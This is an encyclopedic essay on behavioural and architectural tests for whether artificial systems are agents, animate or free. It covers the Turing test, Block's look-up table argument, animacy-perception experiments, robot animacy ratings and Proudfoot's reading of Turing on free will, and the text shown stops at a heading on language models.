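# Tests for whether an artificial system is an agent or is animate

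## What a test for agency or animacy has to settle

An agent is a system that does things, rather than one that things merely happen to. A woman who raises her hand to greet a friend is acting, but if a magnetic pulse to her brain makes the same hand rise, she is not. People can easily make this distinction about each other, but machines are harder to judge. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have proposed many procedures for judging a machine by watching it or talking to it. Some are meant to test for agency, some for free will, and some for whether the machine counts as animate.

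The physicist Neil Gershenfeld asked, in *Is there a Turing test for living rather than thinking*, whether any such test could tell the animate from automata. His question appeared in Edge's *The Last Question*, a collection of questions that scientists and other thinkers were asking themselves. The question draws on the mathematician Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which.

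Gershenfeld's sentence combines at least four questions: whether the thing is alive, whether it acts, whether it chooses freely, and whether it only appears to. These questions can have different answers. A patient under general anaesthetic is alive but does nothing, and viewers readily see triangles on a screen as chasing one another, though the triangles are not alive. A test may settle one of these questions without settling the others.

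### Agents, animate things and free will

Philosophers usually mean more by "acting" than affecting something else, which is the very loose sense in which acid acts on metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who held that an agent is a being that can act intentionally, that is, for a reason. The standard theory adds that a movement is an intentional action when the right mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it in the right way.

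The last four words matter for any test of agency. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. The thought of letting go unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, and the movement achieved what he wanted, but he did not let go on purpose, even though a film of the accident might look just as if he had.

The standard theory may also exclude simple creatures, since they may have no beliefs or intentions. Some philosophers therefore recognise a more basic kind of agency, which some of them link to the way living things maintain themselves. Philosophers also disagree about what having a belief or desire requires. Realists require internal states that represent the world, while instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett require only that treating a system as having beliefs and desires predicts what it will do. Dennett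 calls treating a system this way the intentional stance.

In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), the source of the magnetic pulse example, the philosopher Hong Yu Wong separates two problems that the literature tends to conflate. The problem of action is when a system's behaviour counts as something it does, and the problem of agenthood is whether the system can act at all. Philosophers have worked almost entirely on the problem of action because they studied healthy adult humans, whose agency nobody doubted. A machine's agency is in doubt, so agenthood has to come first, although nobody can settle it without some idea of what the machine's actions would be. Wong also observes that people often feel surer about whether a system is an agent than about whether any one of its movements is an action.

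"Animate" can mean alive, or it can mean moving and acting on its own. Moss is animate only in the first sense, and a robot vacuum cleaner only in the second. Perceived animacy is an observer's impression that something is alive or acts on its own, whether or not that impression is correct.

Free will is the capacity to choose between alternatives and control the resulting action. As Levy (2024) describes the debate in *Free Will*, philosophers usually define the required control as what people need to deserve praise or blame for what they do. Determinism, roughly the thesis that earlier events completely cause every event, seems to threaten free will. Incompatibilists argue that if determinism is true, free will would require control over the laws of nature or over facts that were settled before the agent was born, and nobody has that control. Compatibilists hold that free will can exist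 even if determinism is true. They say that coercion, brainwashing and irresistible urges take freedom away but ordinary causation does not. On one influential compatibilist account, an action is free if it comes from a mechanism that can recognise reasons for and against acting and change the behaviour accordingly.

Many incompatibilists require that the agent could have done otherwise with every physical fact held fixed, and no experimenter can rerun a decision under that condition. Responsiveness to reasons, a compatibilist criterion, is easier to test because an experimenter can change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes. This is why behavioural tests for free will tend to use compatibilist criteria.

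Agency and free will are both different from intelligence, which in this literature means roughly the capacity for thought or reason. Wong notes that some animals act without any advanced powers of reasoning or abstraction. He is less willing to grant that something could be intelligent without being an agent, since thinking a problem through is itself something a thinker does. Consciousness, the having of experiences, is a further question, and evidence that a machine acts is not by itself evidence that it feels anything. Some neuroscientists have argued against free will on the ground that brain activity leading to a movement begins before the person is aware of intending to move. Levy reports a reply, which he has also defended, that consciousness serves to bring information together and need not be present at the moment of decision. If so, a person could make a free decision slightly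 before becoming aware of it.

### Three claims for a test

Suppose that a machine passes some test for agency. What anyone may conclude depends on what the test's proponent claims for it.

The strongest claim is the constitutive one, that agency consists in passing the test. It turns an operational criterion, a procedure anyone can carry out to decide whether a concept applies, into a definition. The weaker, evidential claim is that a pass is a reason to believe the machine is an agent. That reason may be strong or weak, and later discoveries may cancel it. The observer-response claim is that a pass records how observers react to the machine, and one can accept this without taking a view about the machine itself.

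Turing did not make the constitutive claim for his own game. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* points out that he took success in the game to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary, which rules it out as a definition. According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, he told a BBC audience in 1952 that he did not want to define thinking. Others have made the claim on his behalf, and the best-known objection to it shows why it matters whether a test is treated as a definition.

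The objection comes from Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a very large team of programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's remarks are all sensible. A simple machine stores the list. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. This look-up table machine would converse as well as a person for an hour, but Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

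Block was writing about intelligence, but he extends his argument to all behaviour, so it also bears on agency. Sense organs with limited resolution can receive only a finite number of sequences of stimuli in a given time, and programmers could in principle store a response to each. The resulting robot would act in every situation just as a person might, although its programmers had chosen each move in advance. If the constitutive claim is right, this robot is an agent by definition and it makes no sense to ask whether it really is one, yet the question does seem to make sense. A defender of the claim can still accept the robot as an agent, but must then give up the idea that an agent's choices are its own.

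The evidential claim still holds, because nobody could build the table. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long it could sustain an unrestricted conversation. The table must cover every possible conversation, and their number grows exponentially with their length. Shieber generously assumed that the universe could store up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. A table of that size could cover only conversations of up to log₂(10²⁰⁰) bits, or about 670. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the table would run out after some 140 words, which is less than a minute of talk.

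A short conversation might still go well by luck. Shieber deals with this by having a judge hold *k* conversations, drawn at random from all possible ones, and pass the machine if it replies sensibly in three quarters of them. A machine that could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would pass with a probability below e^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. Real judges do not draw their questions at random, but the calculation shows how a limited number of trials can support a conclusion about a general capacity.

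Passing the Turing test still supports only a limited conclusion. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that ruling out a giant table does not rule out every other kind of mere simulation, some of which may be physically possible. Later discoveries can also undermine the evidence. The philosopher James Moor described a machine that passes and is then found to have had a human operating it by remote control. Someone who had taken the pass as evidence would then reconsider.

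The observer-response claim is easiest to see in an experiment that comes close to answering Gershenfeld literally. In 2006, researchers noted that there was no universally acceptable definition of life and proposed an imitation test in which living cells would judge artificial ones. *On the "Life-Likeness" of Synthetic Cells* (Damiano and Stano, 2020) examines a later experiment that put the idea into practice. Lentini and colleagues built synthetic cells that could detect a chemical signal from the bacterium *Vibrio fischeri* and send one back. They used communication among the bacteria as the benchmark. When the bacteria signalled to synthetic cells that could not reply, the activity of 175 bacterial genes differed from the benchmark. When the synthetic cells did reply, 107 genes differed. The replies had removed 68 of the 175 differences, which gave the synthetic cells a score of 39 per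 cent for likeness to life.

A score of 39 per cent is high for a device that expresses two genes. Damiano and Stano object that a simpler cell with a ready-made receptor would get exactly the same score, and so would a far more complex cell, which nobody can yet build, that made over a hundred of its own components. The bacteria respond to the signal regardless of its source. Judged by internal organisation, the synthetic cell that was tested might score below 1 per cent, but this is a guess because there is no agreed standard for the comparison. *Interactive Models in Synthetic Biology* concludes that the procedure measures the living cell's response to mimicry. The 39 per cent is therefore a valid finding about the bacteria but nearly worthless as a measure of life in the synthetic cell.

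In *Turing and Free Will*, Proudfoot interprets Turing as holding that intelligence is a response-dependent concept, meaning that whether it applies depends partly on how observers react, and finds signs of a similar view in his remarks on free will. If agency were like that, observers' reactions would help make a machine an agent, and the observer-response claim would not be fully distinct from the constitutive one. Block worries that human judges may be too easily fooled by a mindless program, or too quick to reject an intelligent one with a mechanical manner. This counts against the response-dependent view, since it would be odd if a machine could gain or lose a mind as its judges became more or less gullible.

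### The physiologist and the field biologist

Settling the doubts about Block's robot and the synthetic cell would require looking inside them. Wong develops this point into a distinction between two ways of studying a candidate.

The architectural approach is to identify the internal organisation that lets undisputed agents act, then look for something similar in the candidate. Theories that use this method differ widely on what to look for. Some philosophers look for a faculty of reason, which lets an agent say why she did what she did. Physiologists distinguish flexible action, which the central nervous system controls, from fixed reflexes such as the knee jerk. Others look for the organisation of a living thing.

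In the behavioural approach, the investigator studies a system as a field biologist would study an unknown species. She can watch it and interact with it but cannot examine its internal workings. She asks whether it behaves as if it were acting, and whether she can make sense of its behaviour without attributing beliefs and desires to it.

Wong criticises both architectural and behavioural tests. Architectural tests risk chauvinism, since a machine may be an agent with an organisation unlike that of any animal. Behavioural tests risk over-attribution, because people see agency in almost anything that moves suggestively. Imitation tests are also chauvinistic, because to pass them an agent must resemble a familiar one. He also thinks that behaviour cannot be decisive, because if investigators found nothing inside a system that could plausibly ground its agency, they would stop calling it an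 agent, however well it had performed. He recommends using both approaches together.

He tried this on ChatGPT. He suggested that researchers hesitated to call it an agent partly because language models did poorly on finer tests such as ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and partly because nobody understood how the architecture produced the replies. The first reason no longer holds, because later models have done much better on the original version of the puzzles. The case for hesitating now depends more on the question of mechanism.

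The two approaches overlap, since behaviour can be evidence about architecture. In Shieber's minute of conversation, for example, the judge learns that the machine contains no giant table without looking inside the machine.

### Four systems for comparison

Four systems make a useful range of cases on which to try any proposed test.

A thermostat switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room is warm enough. A chess program compares possible moves and the likely replies, then plays the move that scores best. Its programmers supplied the rules of the game and the aim of winning.

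A bacterium is a single living cell that takes in nutrients and rebuilds its own parts. Many kinds also swim towards food and away from poisons.

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent combines such a model with tools and a memory that let it carry out tasks over many steps. To fix a software bug, for example, it may search the files, write a fix, run it and try again if the fix fails.

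## Judging by movement: animated shapes and robots

Of the four systems, only the bacterium moves about by itself. In *Perceiving Agency*, the philosopher Mason Westfall notes that people who watch microscope footage of single-celled organisms tend to see them as animate, even if they don't know how the cells work. Most research on this impression has used moving things that are certainly not alive.

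The best-known example is a film of about two and a half minutes that Heider and Simmel described in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They cut a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc out of cardboard, laid them on a lit glass plate and photographed them frame by frame, moving them a little before each exposure. The shapes move in and around a rectangle with a section that opens like a door. In the researchers' summary, the large triangle fights the small one, chases the disc around the inside of the "house" and finally breaks its walls. They explained that they used such terms because a purely geometrical description would have been too hard to follow.

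They showed the film to three groups of women undergraduates and told the first group, of 34, to write down what happened. Thirty-three described the shapes as animate beings, usually people but birds in two cases, and 19 told a connected story. The remaining viewer described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, but by the end she was calling the large triangle "he".

Only this first group's answers give a fair count of spontaneous impressions. The researchers told the second group, of 36, to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, then asked what kind of person each shape was. The answers were very uniform, and 35 of the 36 viewers used words such as "aggressive", "mean" or "bully" for the large triangle. The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards and answered some of the same leading questions. All but two again described human actions, but their stories varied much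 more, so the order of the movements evidently affected which story people saw.

Heider and Simmel wrote that they were studying how viewers' responses depended on what was on the screen, not whether the responses were correct. In the terms of the previous section, they made an observer-response claim. The film would be a poor basis for a stronger claim, since cardboard does nothing by itself. The viewers were partly right to see purpose in the film, because two people had moved the cardboard by hand to suggest such a story, but they attributed the purpose to the shapes rather than to the people.

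### Which movements look animate

Lemaire and Vallortigara (2022), in *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)*, review the cues that make a moving object seem animate. Several of them suggest that the object has its own source of energy, such as starting to move, speeding up or changing direction without being pushed. In one experiment, adults rated simple moving shapes as more animate when the changes of speed and direction were larger, and when a shape kept its long axis pointing the way it was going, as most animals do. Adults also find a shape that moves upwards more animate than one that moves downwards, presumably because gravity can explain a fall.

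Some of this sensitivity does not depend on experience. Newly hatched chicks look for something to become attached to, and experimenters can test them before they have seen anything move. The chicks prefer an object that starts moving by itself to one that moves because something hit it. They also approach dots that trace the joints of a walking hen more readily than they approach dots that drift at random. Dots that trace a walking cat attract them just as much, so they seem to respond to animals in general. Two-day-old human babies also look more at dots that trace a walking animal than at other moving dots.

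No single cue determines whether something looks animate. Westfall points out that a plastic bag in a strong wind moves unpredictably but usually doesn't look animate, while a person walking down the street looks animate despite moving very predictably. A sleeping dog still looks animate. Much also depends on how things move in relation to each other, and the relation researchers have studied most closely is chasing.

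Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl published experiments on the perception of chasing in 2009. Earlier researchers had mostly asked viewers to describe or rate what they saw, so it was hard to tell whether viewers were reporting what they perceived or guessing what the experimenter wanted. The new tasks measured viewers' performance instead. In the first, viewers watched several moving discs and tried to find the "wolf" that was chasing a "sheep". In the second, as Yale Scientific describes it, viewers controlled the sheep and tried to avoid the wolf for a fixed time. The experimenters counted correct detections in the first task and escapes in the second.

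The main variable is "chasing subtlety", the largest angle by which the wolf's heading may stray to either side of the straight line to the sheep. When the angle is zero, viewers soon spot the chase. As it grows, they detect fewer chases, even though the wolf is still pursuing the sheep. *Intact animacy perception during chase detection in ASD*, a study of autism spectrum disorder, used angles of 15, 45 and 75 degrees.

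If the wolf is equally likely to take any heading within an angle θ on either side of the direct line to the sheep, its average speed towards the sheep's position is sin θ/θ times its full speed, with θ in radians. That is 99 per cent of full speed at 15 degrees, 90 per cent at 45 and 74 per cent at 75. At 75 degrees the wolf still pursues the sheep effectively, but its path looks much more like wandering. Gao, Newman and Scholl called pursuit that viewers cannot readily see "stalking". Failing to see a chase is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

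Viewers also see chases that are not there. In later experiments, Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl filled a display with arrow-like darts that moved at random but always pointed at the viewer's cursor. The darts seemed to be hunting the cursor, an impression the researchers called the wolfpack effect. It disappeared when the darts pointed 90 degrees away from the cursor. Westfall reports a version in which viewers had to avoid both the darts and a disc that really was chasing them. They did best when the darts pointed 90 degrees away from the cursor, worse when the darts pointed at the chaser, and worst when the darts pointed at the cursor. Apparently the viewers could not ignore where the darts were pointing, though they had good reason to.

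A less interesting explanation, proposed in *Perceived displacement explains wolfpack effect*, is that people see the centre of a dart as further forward than the experimenters had assumed. A dart that turns to face the cursor therefore also seems to move closer to it, and viewers may be avoiding it because it looks nearer, not because it looks hostile. They still have a vivid impression of being hunted, but on this account their avoidance does not measure that impression.

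Other results suggest that detecting a chase takes more effort than it feels. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* found that each object added to the display lengthened a search twice as much when people looked for a chase as when they looked for objects of the same colour. In *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, people were better at identifying the shape being chased than the one chasing it, which is surprising if the ability to detect chases exists mainly to warn of predators.

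### Scoring robots for animacy

Researchers who build robots usually ask people for their impressions, and many use the Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Its animacy section has six pairs of opposites: dead/alive, stagnant/lively, mechanical/organic, artificial/lifelike, inert/interactive, and apathetic/responsive. People rate the robot from 1 to 5 on each pair, and the average is its animacy score.

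*MOFU* (Mogi, Saito and Nakata, 2026) used this scale to test whether a robot looks more animate when its whole body swells and shrinks. The robot is a fluffy ball on wheels that can grow from about 21 to 28 centimetres tall. Each participant watched one 20-second video and then filled in the questionnaire. The table gives the results for a single robot. The first four conditions, in which it stayed in one place, come from one experiment and the last two from another.

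| What the robot did | Viewers | Mean animacy score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed still | 52 | 2.12 |
| Rotated | 51 | 2.61 |
| Swelled and shrank | 55 | 2.96 |
| Rotated, swelled and shrank | 52 | 3.17 |
| Travelled | 41 | 2.62 |
| Travelled, rotated, swelled and shrank | 40 | 3.16 |

In the first experiment, swelling and shrinking added about 0.7 of a point on average, and rotation added about 0.35. Showing two robots instead of one made no significant difference. The travelling result is less certain because the researchers planned for 128 participants but had only 81. They also added both movements at once, so the gain could have come from either.

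The robot received these scores while following a script. In the first experiment, its body swelled and shrank on a fixed six-second cycle. It had a touch sensor, but the researchers did not use it. The scale also has no pass mark, so a score of 3.17, slightly above the midpoint, does not show that the robot is alive.

Mogi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, partly because its animacy scores overlap with its scores for other qualities. Its six pairs also combine some of the questions that Gershenfeld did not separate. Averaging them hides the difference between moss, which is alive but hardly interactive, and a robot, which may be interactive without being alive.

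People's beliefs about a movement also affect how they respond to it. Cross, Ramsey and colleagues (2016), in *The shaping of social perception by stimulus and knowledge cues*, showed people in a brain scanner short films of a human figure or a robot figure handling objects. They told the participants that some films recorded a real person's movements and that a computer had generated the others, but they had made all the films with the same animation software. Among the 23 participants who believed the story, this information affected activity in brain networks for perceiving people and thinking about their minds more than the figure's appearance did. An observer's reaction to a robot may therefore depend partly on what the observer has heard about it beforehand.

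Children have less background knowledge to draw on than adults, but they don't simply report what they see. In *Between living and nonliving*, Kim, Yi and Lee (2019) showed 120 Korean children aged three to five, 40 of each age, four videos of a woman with a small humanoid robot. None of the children had met a humanoid or animal robot before. In one video, the robot stood still and made meaningless sounds. In another, it stood still but talked sensibly and changed its expression. In a third, it moved at random and made meaningless sounds. In the fourth, it moved, talked and reacted appropriately. After each video, an experimenter asked whether the robot was alive, whether it ate, grew and breathed, whether it was born or made, and whether it could think and feel.

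The three-year-olds tended to call every version of the robot alive. Five-year-olds were more discriminating, but over 70 per cent still said the robot that moved and responded was alive. Responsiveness clearly affected their answers, but movement alone did not. Four-year-olds' answers did not differ significantly between the four versions, which casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' suggestion that movement mattered most to this group. The children also always saw the motionless, unresponsive robot first and the most capable one last, so the order could explain some of the change in the five-year-olds' answers.

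Most of the five-year-olds denied that the robot ate, grew or breathed. The odds that a child called it alive rose almost fourfold for each of two abilities, thinking and feeling, that the child believed it had. These children apparently understood that the robot was not a biological creature, and by "alive" they seem to have meant something closer to having a mind.

Responsiveness seems to matter even to much younger children. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies with children under three. The children did not always understand what a robot was doing or learn from it, but they often did better when it responded to them. This suggests a more demanding test, in which the judge interacts with the candidate instead of watching a recording.

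### Telling a partner from a program without words

Imitation tests usually rely on conversation, but some versions use no speech or text. *A Non-Verbal Turing Test* (Ulrich Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2011) used only gaze. Participants sat in front of a virtual face while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The face then looked either at the same thing as the participant or elsewhere. After a few of these exchanges, the participant said whether another person or a computer program was controlling the eyes.

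A program controlled the face throughout, and the researchers varied how often the face followed the participant's gaze. When participants believed that their possible human partner knew nothing about the task, the more often the face followed their gaze, the more likely they were to judge it human. The pattern changed when the researchers described the partner as cooperative or competitive. Participants judged the eye movements against what they thought a person in that position would be trying to do. Because no person ever controlled the face, the experiment could show what leads people to say "human" but not whether they can tell a human from a program.

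Francesca Ciardo, Davide De Tommaso and Agnieszka Wykowska (2022) tested whether people could tell if a robot was controlled by a person or a program. Two participants in separate rooms each sat beside a humanoid robot called iCub and shared a simple button-pressing task with it. Sometimes the other participant controlled the robot's presses remotely, and sometimes a program did. The program varied its reaction times within the normal human range, although the overall pattern of its timings was not quite human. Participants recognised human control more often than chance would predict, but they could not reliably tell when the program was in control, and the researchers concluded that the robot had passed the test.

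The program passed by waiting a believable time before pressing a button. It did not need to want anything, or to understand the task or its partner. People evidently take variable timing as a sign of a human being, even though it is easy to program.

Malika Auvray, Charles Lenay and John Stewart used an even simpler encounter in their perceptual crossing experiment, reported in 2009. Two blindfolded people in separate places each use a computer mouse to move a cursor along the same invisible line. When a person's cursor meets something, they feel a touch on a finger. The touch feels the same whether they have met the other person's cursor, a fixed object, or a lure that copies the other cursor's movements at a set distance from it. Each person has to click when they meet the other person's cursor.

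The fixed object is fairly easy to rule out, because someone who goes back to it finds it in the same place. The lure is much harder to rule out, because it moves exactly as the partner does, so no analysis of its movements could reveal that it is not a person. The only difference is that when two people's cursors meet, both feel a touch, but when someone meets the lure, only that person feels it.

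About 66 per cent of the participants' clicks were on the partner, 23 per cent on the lure and 11 per cent on the fixed object. Of the touches they felt, about 52 per cent came from the partner, 15 per cent from the lure and 33 per cent from the fixed object. Relative to how often they touched each one, participants were no more likely to click on the partner than on the lure. They clicked on the partner more often than on the lure because they met the partner more often, which suggests that they were not recognising one another.

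These meetings were frequent because both people were searching. When the two cursors cross, both people feel it and turn back, so they cross again and again. When someone touches the lure, that person turns back, but the partner feels nothing and moves away, taking the lure along. The pair solved the problem through their interaction, although neither person could reliably tell whether a touch came from the partner or the lure.

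Perceptual crossing comes closer to testing for agency than a film does, because a recording of a person's movements would fail it. The test picks out things that respond to being touched. A very simple program that reversed direction at every contact would presumably draw a human partner into the same back-and-forth, and the partner would click to report meeting another person.

### From looking animate to being an agent

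These experiments count against inferring that something is animate, in either sense of the word, just because it looks animate. Cardboard shapes, randomly moving darts and a ball on a six-second cycle all give that impression. Living things can also look inanimate. Most plants do at normal speed, although time-lapse film can make a growing plant seem to explore its surroundings.

Westfall defends the impression of animacy by asking what people are perceiving when they have it. He first argues that people see animacy rather than infer it. When two pictures appear side by side, people can turn their eyes to the one containing an animal in about 120 milliseconds. In a separate experiment, people took 160 to 200 milliseconds to look at a diamond whose colour they knew in advance. People clearly see colour rather than infer it, and they respond to animals at least as fast.

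Westfall then argues that people see agency. If they saw life, they would be wrong about nearly every plant. Children distinguish animate from inanimate things well before they accept that plants are alive. This earlier distinction persists in adults. Even biology professors, when they have to answer quickly, tend to make mistakes such as classing moving artefacts as living and plants as not living. People also can't be seeing only a kind of motion that organisms produce, because a deer standing perfectly still can startle a hiker. Westfall thinks agency fits better because it would be useful to notice predators, prey and members of one's own species, and noticing them prompts people to wonder what those creatures want or know.

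A sceptic can reply that the visual system detects only certain shapes and patterns of motion that happen to correlate with agents. Westfall answers that there would be no point in tracking those patterns unless they indicated agents. He admits this assumes that what a mental state represents depends on what it is for. Many philosophers, though not all, accept some version of that assumption.

If Westfall is right, plants are no longer counterexamples, because the impression is not an impression of life. He also claims that the impression is mostly accurate, which is plausible in natural surroundings. Lemaire and Vallortigara give the example of a branch that moves because of the wind or because a bird is on it. Outside a laboratory, something that starts moving by itself, changes speed and turns to follow another moving thing is very likely to be an animal. Chicks and newborn babies probably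 would not have inherited a preference for such cues if the cues were usually misleading.

The reliability of these cues depends as much on the surroundings as on the eye. They work in a wood because little else there produces them. Designers of animations and companion robots produce them on purpose, often only to make the object seem animate. The cues are therefore weak evidence of agency in such objects, just as birdsong is weak evidence of birds in a room where a recording is playing.

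Westfall observes that someone who discovers that the wind was moving a leaf stops regarding it as animate. Learning about a robot's motor should not necessarily have the same effect, because animals' movements also have physical explanations, in terms of nerves and muscles. The wind is an outside cause, whereas a motor is inside the robot, as muscles are inside an animal. An investigator would therefore have to know what controls the motor before deciding whether the robot was acting.

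A bacterium looks animate under the microscope and is alive, but whether it is an agent depends on what agency requires, and footage of its movement can't settle that. Westfall thinks that acting requires certain mental states. For the sake of argument, he allows that single-celled organisms may not be agents, in which case people who see agency in them are mistaken. On a more basic account of agency, those people could be right.

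Movement is even less informative about the other three systems. A thermostat and a chess program would normally look inanimate, but this is not evidence against their being agents, because neither has to move about to work. A robot arm that played the chess program's moves might look more animate, but the program would still choose them in the same way. A language-model agent has no body to watch, and observers judge it mostly by what it writes.

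## Judging by conversation: programs that pass for human

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described his imitation game without a machine. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator in another. The interrogator sends them typed questions and tries to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.

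The players type their messages so that their voices and looks don't affect the result, because Turing saw no point in penalising a machine for its appearance. The interrogator can ask about almost anything. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105,621, when the correct answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but a machine would presumably be more convincing if it was slow and unreliable at arithmetic.

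Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. This figure was a forecast, though people often treat it as a pass mark. The game's rule is to compare the interrogator's mistakes about the machine with those the same interrogator would make about the man.

### Three readings of the game

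Philosophers disagree about why Turing thought a question about a game could replace a question about thinking. Diane Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, compares two standard explanations with her own. On the behaviourist reading, Turing held that intelligence consists in intelligent behaviour, so a machine that behaves intelligently is intelligent. On the evidential reading, which James Moor defended, people explain one another's behaviour by supposing that certain inner processes cause it, and a machine's success in the game would give them good reason to suppose that it has such processes too.

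Proudfoot thinks neither reading fits what Turing wrote. A behaviourist who wanted to know how well a machine behaves could set it a series of tasks. The game instead records whether an interrogator is fooled, which might happen because the interrogator is gullible, and it includes a human rival for no obvious behaviourist reason. The evidential reading conflicts with a 1952 radio discussion. Turing's colleague Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method. Turing agreed, and added that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they regard what it does as "unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking.

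Her own reading starts from a version of the game that Turing described in 1948. A poor chess player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person who chooses moves by following written rules, and may find it hard to tell which one it is. Just before describing this game, Turing wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person might find the machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, would not.

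Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept, which Proudfoot takes to mean response-dependent. On a response-dependent theory of colour, a standard example, a thing is red if and only if it looks red to normal viewers in normal conditions. The corresponding claim about machines is that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game where any subject is allowed. This claim uses "if" rather than "if and only if" because Turing did not think that a machine had to pass in order to think.

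This reading explains why the game needs a judge and why Turing wanted the judge to be an average person rather than an expert on machines. But the case for it is less secure than Proudfoot suggests. Turing's remarks describe when people are tempted to call something intelligent, and someone could accept them as claims about psychology while denying that the temptation helps make the thing intelligent. Passing the test can be evidence of intelligence or agency whether or not Turing thought of it that way.

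### The look-up table argument

Block aimed his look-up table machine at the behaviourist reading. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If the behaviourist reading is right, anything that can reply sensibly to whatever a judge types is intelligent.
2. A look-up table machine could reply sensibly to whatever a judge types.
3. A look-up table machine is not intelligent, because it only retrieves replies that its programmers chose.
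4. Therefore the behaviourist reading is wrong.

Block's argument against the behaviourist definition requires only that the machine be possible in principle, because a definition must be correct for imaginary cases as well as real ones. Shieber's point that nobody could build the table therefore doesn't refute the argument. According to Proudfoot, Block conceded in 1995 that the number of stored conversations would be "too vast to exist".

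Because the table is physically impossible, it is not a counterexample to a claim restricted to real machines, which is why Proudfoot includes the words "in the actual world" in her account. She finds support for this restriction in the 1952 discussion. Newman said that in an hour or so he could write a routine that would analyse chess completely and find the best move, but that it would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing agreed that the time a machine would take was the real technical difficulty.

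The computer scientist Drew McDermott questions the third premise. He argues that a large enough table could be computationally equivalent to a very clever program, in which case calling it intelligent might not be a mistake.

Someone who treats the test only as evidence can accept the whole argument, because evidence can be good without being conclusive. A footprint in the sand is good evidence that a person walked there, even though someone could have faked it.

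### Surprise as a test of free will

Turing expressed his views on free will mainly in his replies to people who denied that machines could originate anything. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the 1940s the physicist Douglas Hartree and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson raised similar objections about electronic computers. Many philosophers of the time understood free will as the power to originate one's own actions, so Proudfoot treats these exchanges as a debate about free will even where nobody used the phrase.

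Turing replied in a BBC radio talk on 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951). He granted that a machine can do only what people order it to do, but pointed out that they may not know what their orders will lead to. If a program resulted in the machine's "doing something interesting which we had not anticipated", he would be "inclined to say that the machine had originated something". He compared the machine to a pupil who does something that nobody explicitly taught him.

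Proudfoot finds a form of compatibilism in this answer because Turing had just said that a programmed computer's behaviour is "completely determined". Turing considered making the machine's choices depend on a roulette wheel or a supply of radium, then said that this was unnecessary. A machine that used the digits of π to make its choices would look random to anyone who didn't know how it worked, although each choice followed a fixed rule. A year earlier, he had said that some people describe a computer with a random element as having free will, but that he would not use the phrase himself. If a completely determined machine can originate something, determinism does not rule out free will in the sense Lovelace's successors meant.

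Most compatibilists say that an agent's actions are free because of some feature of the agent, such as its responsiveness to reasons. On Proudfoot's reading of Turing, no such feature is enough, because freedom also depends on how a suitable observer responds to the agent.

The suitable observer is a teacher. Turing imagined a simple "child machine" that would learn from experience under a competent schoolmaster who was forbidden any detailed knowledge of its inner workings. Proudfoot builds on this to propose that a computer is the ultimate origin of its actions if, in the actual world, it appears so to average educators while they teach it to generalise from experience. The teaching matters because not every surprise is evidence that the machine originated its action, and Turing admitted that machines often surprised him merely because he had predicted their behaviour hastily.

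The philosopher Jack Copeland reads Turing differently, as holding that a deterministic machine can convincingly imitate a brain that has free will, but that its apparent freedom is, in Turing's phrase, "mere sham". Proudfoot replies that someone who believed this would not be inclined to say that the machine had originated something. Her reply is somewhat persuasive, since Turing used the phrase only on the assumption that people have free will but their behaviour cannot reveal it. He said he did not know how to decide between this possibility and free will being an illusion. Still, her interpretation depends heavily on a remark about what Turing was inclined to say, and that remark was about originating something, not about free will.

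The teacher's ignorance causes a more serious problem. If she later studies the machine until she can predict everything it does, it will stop surprising her, even though it has not changed. Proudfoot can say that the teacher is no longer a suitable observer, just as someone looking at a white wall under a red lamp is badly placed to judge its colour. But unlike the red lamp, knowing how something works normally makes people better at judging what it is.

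A thermostat does not meet Proudfoot's condition, because nobody teaches it and it rarely surprises anyone who knows how it works. A chess program may surprise its programmer, but one with fixed rules also fails the condition because it does not learn. A language-model agent fits the condition best of the four comparison systems, because it is produced by training and its trainers cannot follow in detail what goes on inside it. The condition is only sufficient, so a system that fails it might still have free will.

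### Language models in the three-party game

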